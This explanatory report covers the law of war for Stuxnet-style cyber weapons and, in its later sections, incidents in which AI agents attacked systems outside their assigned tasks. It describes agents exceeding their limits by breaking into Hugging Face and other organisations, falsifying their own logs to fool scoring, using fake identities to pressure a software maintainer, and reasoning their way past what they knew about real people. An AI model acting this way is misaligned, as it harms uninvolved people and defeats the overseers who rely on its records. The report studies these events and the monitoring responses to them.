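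How the server fails also matters. Hospital staff may have a plan for losing the connection altogether, but they may not notice if the server keeps running and sends late or false data. An attack that only corrupts data may therefore hurt patients more than one that destroys the server. Stuxnet's method carries this danger in particular because it relied on false readings. At Natanz those readings went to people and equipment inside the target, but on a shared server they could also mislead the civilian user.

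The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to consider whether it could disable the air defences without touching the server, or attack when the hospital depends on the server less. To do this, the attacker has to know that the hospital depends on the server at all. Outsiders may not be able to see such links, such as a health ministry using the foreign ministry's mail server, so the attacker may have to spy inside the system before the attack.

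Shared systems like this are common. Acton reports that the overwhelming majority of American military communications probably pass through public networks. Natanz was an easier case because its controllers ran machinery at one plant and had no known outside users.

States could agree to mark the computers of hospitals and other protected places, as a red cross marks a building. But an army could put the mark on its own computers, and checking for the mark might expose a hidden program. The mark also helps only if the attacker sees it. Rowe recalls that in 2001 American pilots in Afghanistan bombed a Red Cross warehouse because they were flying too high to see the large red cross on its roof.

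### Stuxnet under these rules

If the law of war applied to Stuxnet, the attackers would first have had to show that Natanz was a military objective. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations is normally a civilian object, while one that supplies a weapons programme is a much stronger candidate. At the time of the attack Natanz was producing low-enriched uranium, and the United States and Israel feared what Iran would do next. The law takes account of an object's intended future use, but an ability to make bomb material is not the same as an intention to make it. Whether Natanz was a military objective therefore depends on intelligence about Iran's plans, not on how well the worm recognised centrifuges.

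Whether Stuxnet attacked the computers it infected outside Natanz is a separate question. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how existing law applies to cyber warfare, defines a cyberattack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. By this definition, placing an inactive payload on an office computer is not an attack. Making the computer crash is harder to classify, because a crash may stop the machine from working without damaging it.

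Rowe is much stricter, arguing that tampering with software that civilians use is ethically similar to harming them directly. He compares it to poisoning a community's well. He also thinks that almost any cyber weapon involves perfidy, the unlawful pretence of being a civilian, because it has to pose as legitimate software or a legitimate user. Stuxnet did this with a stolen digital certificate.

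Rowe's second argument applies the existing rule too broadly. The 1977 protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, but Stuxnet was meant to break machines. The well comparison fits a program that damages every computer it enters better than one that, like Stuxnet, is inactive on most of them. Still, he is right that the attackers knowingly used other people's computers to reach their target.

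If Natanz was a military objective, the known harm to bystanders was probably not excessive. Crashed computers and cleanup costs are minor by the standards of war. The plant's workers were at greater risk, since the attack strained fast-spinning machines filled with toxic gas. Rowe mentions an Iranian allegation that a centrifuge explosion caused by Stuxnet killed a worker, though other accounts of the operation report no deaths. Even if no one died, the attackers should have counted the danger to workers as part of the expected harm.

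Stuxnet's makers took some precautions very seriously, above all testing the payload and limiting what it would attack. But the payload had no known check for people nearby, and its makers had no known way to call it off once it was on a controller. They might have needed one if they had learned of a mistake or if a conflict had ended. Rowe warns that nobody may be able to stop an automated weapon when hostilities are over.

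The 2010 Hudson Institute essay concluded that Stuxnet might be a real example of spreading code that complies with the law of war. It relied on early press reports and wrongly named Bushehr as a second target. Its argument about the payload has held up well, but it said little about whether the attackers were entitled to damage the Natanz plant at all.

### Whether the attack was lawful at all

The law of war applies only in an armed conflict, and neither the United States nor Israel was openly at war with Iran when Stuxnet was active. A different body of law covers the decision to use force. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A state may also consent to the use of force on its own territory.

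The ban on the use of force has no exception for precise attacks. If Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force, it would have been unlawful even if the worm had never left Natanz.

The legality of the operation involves three questions that people often confuse.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a use of force? | The Charter forbids force unless an exception applies | The Tallinn experts agreed that it was |
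| Was it an armed attack? | The victim may use force in self-defence | The Tallinn experts disagreed |
| Was there an armed conflict? | Distinction, proportionality and the other rules of war apply | Unsettled |

The Washington Times (2013) reported the experts' views from an interview with Michael Schmitt, lead author of the manual, which about 20 researchers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that international law has no well-defined threshold for a use of force in cyberspace, but that an operation qualifies "at a minimum" if it harms people or damages objects. Stuxnet clearly met that standard because it broke centrifuges.

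The experts disagreed on whether the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack. If it was, Iran could have used force in self-defence, within limits. If not, Iran was limited to peaceful responses under the UN Charter, although the operation was still unlawful unless the attackers had a valid justification.

The Washington Times added that an armed attack marks the start of a conflict to which the laws of war apply. This merges two separate questions. A state's right to defend itself comes from the UN Charter, while the laws of war apply whenever an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. They could therefore apply to Stuxnet even if it was not an armed attack.

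The United States and Israel could have claimed to be defending themselves against a future nuclear attack. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but this would be hard to argue for Natanz because Iran had no nuclear weapon. Neither government has made the argument publicly. The newspaper concluded that Stuxnet was probably illegal.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Washington Times that the experts behind the manual were "writing way ahead of practice". He thought a cyberattack would generally not be an act of force, and pointed out that the 2007 attacks on Estonia had not led NATO to invoke its promise of collective defence. But those attacks disabled networks without breaking machinery, so they are a poor guide to Stuxnet. Lewis's point about practice is stronger, because states make international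 law and had said little about such cases. Schmitt agreed that scholars do not make law.

Some governments have since published their own tests. One, collected in *Use of force* by CCDCOE, the same NATO-linked centre in Estonia, is whether an operation could reasonably be expected to cause "serious or extensive" damage. Breaking about 1,000 centrifuges could well meet this test, but it is more open to argument than the Tallinn experts' standard.

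### Where governments stand

Only 37 states have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). That is fewer than one in five UN members.

In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, reviewed what governments said in 2025. They still affirmed that the law of war applies to cyber operations in armed conflict, but were "notably silent" on how to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions. They did not agree on when a cyber operation starts an armed conflict, whether disabling a system counts as an attack, or whether data is an object that the law protects.

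In its 2025 final report, a UN working group also affirmed the law without settling these questions. The group stressed that the law of war applies only in armed conflict, and warned against invoking it in a way that could make conflict seem legitimate. This concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why states say so little about operations during a war that has already begun. Biller thinks states are reluctant to adopt positions that might limit their own operations.

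The silence is most useful to a state that wants to disable civilian services without breaking anything. It can argue that such an operation is not an attack, in which case the rules on attacks would not protect the people who depend on those services. Biller expected states to use more such operations in 2026 and AI to make legal review of individual operations harder.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, is pressing governments on this gap. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that cyber operations can severely disrupt essential services and destroy civilian data without causing physical damage. The ICRC counts these effects among the most important cyber threats to civilians.

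In July 2026, governments discussed the law again in New York, at the first substantive session of the UN's Global Mechanism, the forum that followed the working group. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the ICRC urged them to reach a stronger shared understanding of how the law protects civilians, infrastructure and data. Russia instead emphasised new, legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). A new treaty could clarify the rules, but it would take years to negotiate, and states that avoid explaining the existing law might be just as vague in a treaty.

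### Britain's stated principles

Britain has described its approach in more detail than most states. The National Cyber Force says its operations are accountable, precise and calibrated. It defines "accountable" as legal and ethical, and "precise" as carefully timed and targeted using a deep understanding of the systems involved. "Calibrated" means it assesses an operation's impact, including the risk of escalation, and responds if circumstances change.

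It also says it designs its tools to be predictable and controllable. Ministers approve its activities, lawyers advise on them, and judges and a parliamentary committee oversee them. Each operation goes through several stages of approval. These procedures address decisions that cannot be automated, such as whether damaging a correctly identified system is justified.

The British unit, however, seeks precision differently from Stuxnet's makers. It generally avoids spending much on tools with one narrow purpose and prefers "blocks of capability" that it can adapt to many operations with little change. Precision then depends less on limits written into the program than on the staff who adapt it and choose where to use it. Such a tool is quicker to prepare, but others who obtain it would not be bound by Britain's approval process.

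The Irregular Warfare Initiative finds it unclear how to calibrate offensive operations so that they are proportionate. The National Cyber Force admits that it is often very hard to measure the effect of a covert operation. It can tell fairly easily whether a piece of technology has stopped working, but not how much this has hindered an opponent.

The force says it generally does not publicly acknowledge individual operations, because that would help opponents improve their defences. RUSI's commentary argues that Britain could be more open without revealing every operation. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, the commander responsible for the force, confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. As Matthews reported, he declined to identify any of them, so the public cannot compare them with the principles.

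## What AI agents have done outside their assigned targets

Stuxnet's makers decided what it would damage before they released it. An AI agent, which uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, decides much more while it is running. During 2026, two AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that agents had attacked systems nobody had assigned to them. None of these agents was a weapon, and most were being tested, but the cases are the best public evidence of what agents do when an assigned target proves too hard.

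### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Their task came from ExploitGym, a set of exercises, and required each agent to break into practice software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

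According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal, and into OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

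Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

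Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Many of the agents had exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, and they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the exercises, but they had read a paper describing the test and expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

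Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in the reasoning it wrote before acting, then went ahead. Another stopped because the task did not cover Hugging Face, but resumed when a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. A person reading the instructions could easily have seen where the task ended, and evidently many of the agents could too.

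Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. One team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed.

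The known harm was limited. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered public models, data or software, though it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. OpenAI's agents also copied some private test data to a public page.

OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs and isolated its test systems more strictly from the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors.

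### Records that the agents altered

Investigators relied heavily on transcripts, the logs of what each agent did and wrote. Because the agents expected the scoring system to read these logs, some developed a way to make a log show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed larger ones.

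Stuxnet also falsified what its victims saw, but its makers had designed it to do so. These agents falsified their own developer's records without being asked. An organisation that relied on such logs to confirm which systems an agent had touched would have to protect the logs from the agent as well as from outsiders.

The investigation concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, so it left out the later break-in at OpenAI. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say it did.

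### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI asked agents to solve a challenge, such as retrieving protected data, on a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

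AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with action outside the task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. In other attempts, agents sent harmful files to real people or planted hidden instructions for other AI systems.

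AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test computer on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. They found no real-world harm, but AISI thought several cases had come close to causing it, because somebody's caution had stopped the agents and no technical barrier would have.

Errors and omissions in the test partly explain the agents' behavior. In a number of runs, AISI set the task up incorrectly, so an agent could conclude that it had no solution within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. But some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

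One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with directions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs were not independent, nine out of 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this if each run started fresh.

AISI has since tightened its control over internet access and begun building monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

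### Replaying the attack with better information

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggested that the model may have mistaken real people for simulated ones, in which case better information would have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

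An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that either suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the live internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 steps, while a second program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

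After about four additions to the information, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. Even with 16 additions, it still went on to attack in every trial the researchers observed.

A direct order had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 trials (12 per cent), though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The order appeared in the model's own summary, whereas an operator would normally put it in the original instructions, where it might carry more weight.

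In the replays, the model attacked even though it had the correct information and could repeat it when asked. Stuxnet faced a different risk, because better intelligence would have corrected any mistake its makers had made about Natanz.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In one case, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which is hard to explain as random error. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

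Such reasoning would also weaken the kind of monitoring OpenAI now relies on. A monitor may not flag an agent's action if the agent's reasoning includes "this person is part of the simulation". According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar case for this reason.

### Did newer models behave better?

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. The other six models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident separately, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

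Better training may explain the improvement, but Opus 5.5 also wrote more often that somebody might be testing it, and models that do so generally refrain from attacking. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much each cause contributed to the change. If the model held back only because it recognised a test, its good record in tests is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Stuxnet did not have this problem, because its checks worked the same way in Langner's laboratory as they did at a factory.

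Not every developer's models improved. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI ran those simulations before Astra's release, with the model's cyber filters off. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be very informative.

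### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic has disclosed two further groups of cases. The more serious group is four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and Claude had a live connection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model attacked a real company's website in four runs and another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

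These cases resemble the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade more closely than the British ones do, because the people in charge had supplied false information about the target. They also show how such mistakes can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It has told everyone affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector the company built that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access.

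The second group is milder but closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October and describes four kinds of conduct:

- using a flaw in software to run commands on somebody else's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that its owner had put behind a fee or an access token;
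- getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Most cases began when Claude could not finish a job as instructed and worked round the obstacle instead of stopping. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the jobs included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, none of them related to hacking. By the same account, Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents vague tasks every day.

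Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and judged these cases much less severe than the four break-ins. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

### When people chose the targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People picked the organisations, and Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got into a small number of the organisations.

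The group's members stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it, or to decide what data to take. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts, warned organisations and worked with the authorities, and it later improved its detection of such use.

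Anthropic's account mentions no organisation that Claude attacked against the group's wishes. This is weak evidence that people can hold an agent to chosen targets if they approve each major step, because Anthropic was looking for misuse of its product and had no particular reason to look for intrusions that the spies themselves would have considered errors. The operation was also espionage, where a mistake such as copying the wrong file does less damage than stopping the wrong pump would in an attack on infrastructure.

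In this case the agent followed instructions, and the victims were still harmed. The harm came from the people who used Claude, whereas in the Hugging Face incident the developer had not wanted a real attack.

### How far the evidence applies to a military tool

The incidents show that capable agents built on models from more than one developer sometimes go beyond an assigned target, in some cases after recognising the limit. They do not show how often a system built for military use would do so.

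The figures that look like error rates do not measure how likely an agent is to act outside its assigned target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5 per cent of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and less than 1 per cent if there were 90,000. Neither figure is the chance that an agent working alone would do the same, because most of the 700 were following others. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts would give a tiny rate, but the company deliberately included a wide range of transcripts, many of them from tasks that gave the model no occasion to attack anything.

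The Hugging Face case also shows why the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of separate risks. If an operator runs 700 copies of an agent and they can communicate, one agent's discovery can send hundreds after the same wrong target, much as identical systems would all pass or all fail Stuxnet's checks together.

OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that ordinary products are less dangerous than the test results implied. But a military tool would have to attack computers on command, so its makers would presumably remove or loosen the filters that block hacking, as the testers did. They might add other limits instead, but nobody has published results for an agent set up that way.

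Unsolvable tasks could well arise in military use too. A defender may have fixed the flaw an operation depends on, or moved the equipment. Stuxnet stayed inactive when a plant did not match its target, and its makers only missed a chance to attack. Several of the agents in these tests kept looking for another way to succeed, which in some cases led them to other people's systems.

The public learned of these incidents because the developers and AISI had reason to examine their own logs and chose to publish what they found. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it but could not tell whose until OpenAI came forward. A state running a secret operation would have far less reason to publish its findings, so the public might never learn that a military agent had made an error.

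## Judging whether an AI-driven tool could be kept within its targets

Outsiders may never learn of a military AI agent's errors, so the checks people can make before releasing it matter a lot. Stuxnet's makers could test the conditions under which it would cause harm, because they had written those conditions into its code. An AI agent receives a goal and works out its route and actions as it goes, so nobody has a list before release of the systems it will enter or the commands it will give there.

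*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) distinguished passive from active control of malicious software. Under passive control, a program observes its surroundings and follows its own internal logic, while under active control somebody outside decides what it does next. Stuxnet's payload and an unsupervised AI agent would both count as passively controlled. But in 2013 internal logic meant rules that a programmer had written, whereas an AI agent's internal logic includes the model's judgement about an unfamiliar network, which nobody can read in advance.

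Written rules can also fail. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether it had already infected a computer, but its author made it infect the computer anyway one time in seven and tested it too little, so it spread much faster than he expected. Raymond and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet's limit of three infections per USB stick did not work either, although Symantec had described the worm deleting itself after the third. Still, anyone with the code can read or run it to find a broken rule.

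### What tests can establish

Suppose an agent chooses one of five actions at each of 20 steps. It could then follow 5²⁰ different sequences, or about 95 trillion. Testers can try only a sample. If every trial is independent and has the same chance p that the agent leaves the permitted systems, the chance of n clean trials in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI agent strays outside its targets in one operation in 1,000, its chance of completing every trial without straying falls below 5 per cent only after about 3,000 trials. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent strays less often than that.

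Small error rates also add up over a long operation. If an agent had a one in 1,000 chance of touching a wrong system with each action, it would do so at least once in about 39 per cent of 500-action operations. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an article by Lennart Maschmeyer for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face took 17,600 actions in four days. To keep the overall chance of an error at 1 per cent over an operation of that length, the chance per action would have to be about one in 1.75 million.

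This assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably come in clusters, because an agent with a wrong model of a network will keep acting on it. At the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer operations have errors, but those that do have more of them.

Test results apply best to networks that resemble the test network. Stuxnet's makers had one plant to copy, but the makers of a general tool may not know where somebody will use it. A new version of the underlying model could also make earlier test results obsolete. Some models also seem to behave better when they detect signs of a test, as the British replays of Claude suggested.

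### The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme

The US Army wants a tool that makes many of its own decisions. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents obtained by The Intercept to describe ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme of Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations. In the documents, which are meant for potential contractors, the Army asks for agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and find and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling them completely or temporarily. The programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

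Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report, describes agents that would move from device to device much as a worm does, copy themselves to other devices and delete themselves when finished. They would work in the cloud and on air-gapped systems, and report back as little as possible. The Army could give them some "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but they would also have to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior".

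Some of the information needed to judge this is public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found the requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with an Army technology centre. Companies submitted 65 papers, and on 8 October the organisers chose one bid without naming the company. Slides from June show a prototype due about 23 November, some six months after work started. That date looks optimistic, since the chosen company was still waiting for a contract on 20 October.

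The triggers sound like Stuxnet's conditions and, if equally strict, might confine the final attack as well. But the published descriptions do not cover how exact a trigger must be or what an agent may do before meeting one. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. Secrecy about a weapon in development is normal, so the missing information is not evidence that the Army lacks safeguards.

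The command describes its current practice more cautiously. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Eubank also said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*).

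Eubank described what agents did in 2026, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE is meant for later use. The board's method also suits repeated work, because people can watch an agent do the same task many times before they trust it, but an attack on an unfamiliar network may happen only once.

### What an agent passes through on its way

Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security company Abundant and has worked on cybersecurity for Microsoft and the US government, told The Intercept that "the target may well be hit," but asked, "what path will it take?" In his example, an adversary is directing its attacks from computers inside an American water utility, and an agent sent to stop those attacks might take the utility down too. Anderson also worried about small businesses and law firms, many of which have no security staff.

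Checks like Stuxnet's would not remove this danger, because they control only the final attack. Stuxnet's payload did nothing on the computers it only passed through, but an AI agent might have a reason to change something on each one.

In Anderson's example, the utility's computers are also part of the enemy's equipment, so even a perfect description of the target would include them. A general order to neutralise threats would not settle whether stopping the attacks was worth the risk to the water supply, so somebody would have to decide that.

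### How an agent might be more careful than fixed code

Fixed code can respond only to features its makers thought of. If attackers did not know that a hospital shared an army's server, a program like Stuxnet would identify the server as its target and disable it. An AI agent might find drug records there, recognise what they were and leave the server running, making up for a gap in the attackers' intelligence, which Stuxnet's checks could not do.

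An agent might also notice that a target had changed. If it found that a military warehouse had been converted to store food, it could in principle abandon the attack, as the law of war requires.

An AI-driven tool might also enter far fewer computers than the later versions of Stuxnet. Raymond and colleagues observed that attackers who give up self-copying can target one person or organisation more precisely, but less reliably, since they usually need somebody to open a file or a link. An agent that examined each network before moving on might avoid much of the needless spread. However, the published plans for ECHOTRIBBLE include self-copying, so an autonomous tool might still enter many computers.

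Some of these benefits do not require an agent that acts alone. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy, describes AI systems that help people plan an attack by combining information on how civilian and military systems depend on each other. Such a system might find the hospital's link to the server before the attack, and a person would decide what to do about it. But it could use only information the attackers already had, while an agent inside the network might discover more.

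People who argue that an AI agent would take more care than fixed code assume that it acts on what it notices. Claude Mythos 5 often described its attack as harmful when researchers asked, then carried on in the replays. An agent that recognises a hospital might therefore still attack it. Nobody has published a test that compares a military agent with fixed code on the same mixed network, so any gain in precision is unmeasured.

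### Misjudgement, unwanted means and speed

An AI agent can be wrong about which system it is in. Maschmeyer notes that language models make things up, and that an agent sent to take data from one organisation might attack its cloud provider or software supplier instead. The agent might also invent the data, and he asks how its handlers would find out. The same problem would arise in sabotage if an agent wrongly reported that it had disabled the right machine.

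Maschmeyer recommends that defenders build systems to mislead AI intruders, because models are easily deceived. If agents were known to spare hospitals, an army would have a reason to make its own servers look like a hospital's. An agent trained to expect this trick might then mistake a real hospital's servers for disguised military ones. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it treated a real person as part of a simulation.

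An agent can also understand its goal but pursue it in ways its operators did not want. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. He saw a real chance that a powerful system with poorly built controls would pursue its goal in unintended ways. The break-ins of 2026 support him on this point. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, called a mandate for autonomous systems to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous". He founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but his concern about attacks on unintended systems is based on the same public incidents.

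Human review could catch some of these errors, but it is slow. If a person needed two minutes to check each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, the checks would take about 587 hours, so keeping up over the four days would have required about 18 people working eight hours a day. A military could assign that many people to an important operation, but people who approve thousands of actions may stop reading them carefully.

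Operators can instead approve only the main steps and leave everything in between to the agent, as the Chinese-linked group did when it used Claude for espionage in 2025. A small group that broke into parts of the Mexican government kept closer control. According to Maschmeyer, it guided AI models with more than 1,000 instructions, which made the people a clear bottleneck. Both operations could be described as having a human in the loop, so the phrase alone gives little idea of how much anyone checks.

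Commanders will be under pressure to check an agent's work less. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, and much of that advantage would disappear if a person had to repeat the work. According to Breaking Defense, he also told reporters that it was unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster" when largely autonomous tools could find and attack flaws before defenders fixed them. If defences become automatic too, an attacker who pauses for approval may lose access. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that states have powerful incentives to build agents that can run whole campaigns independently, and asks how states can keep their own use of such agents from creating new risks.

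The Army is still considering how much autonomy to allow AI agents in cyber defence. Its cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, described a project in which agents would respond to intrusions with a human operator, or perhaps in future on their own. He acknowledged to AFCEA, a military communications association, that this raised policy and legal questions. Those questions are harder for an offensive agent, which would act on networks that the Army does not own or fully understand.

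### Broad attacks and specific ones

Maschmeyer argues that automation suits attacks on many targets better than an attack on one. The Chinese-linked group succeeded against a few of about 30 organisations, which may be enough for a spy who can use information from any of them. He thinks a group that had needed to succeed against one particular high-value organisation would most likely have failed.

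Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting into any one target. Against 30 similar but unrelated targets, it would succeed about three times on average and have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An operator who needed one particular target would still have a 10 per cent chance. Natanz was such a target, because breaking into a different plant would not have slowed Iran's enrichment.

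Maschmeyer interprets the success of Xbow, an AI system that reached the top of a public ranking of hackers in June 2025, in the same way. It had submitted nearly 1,000 flaws, but many were fairly basic. He also thinks agents' generic tools and heavy-handed methods make them easy to detect. People can correct this by guiding an agent, but then they give up speed, the trade-off he described for cyber operations generally.

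An AI agent can fail to get into its target without hitting the wrong one. If it tries one military network, fails and stops, it may harm nobody else. It endangers bystanders if it looks for another way in, or if its operators respond to the low success rate by attacking more organisations.

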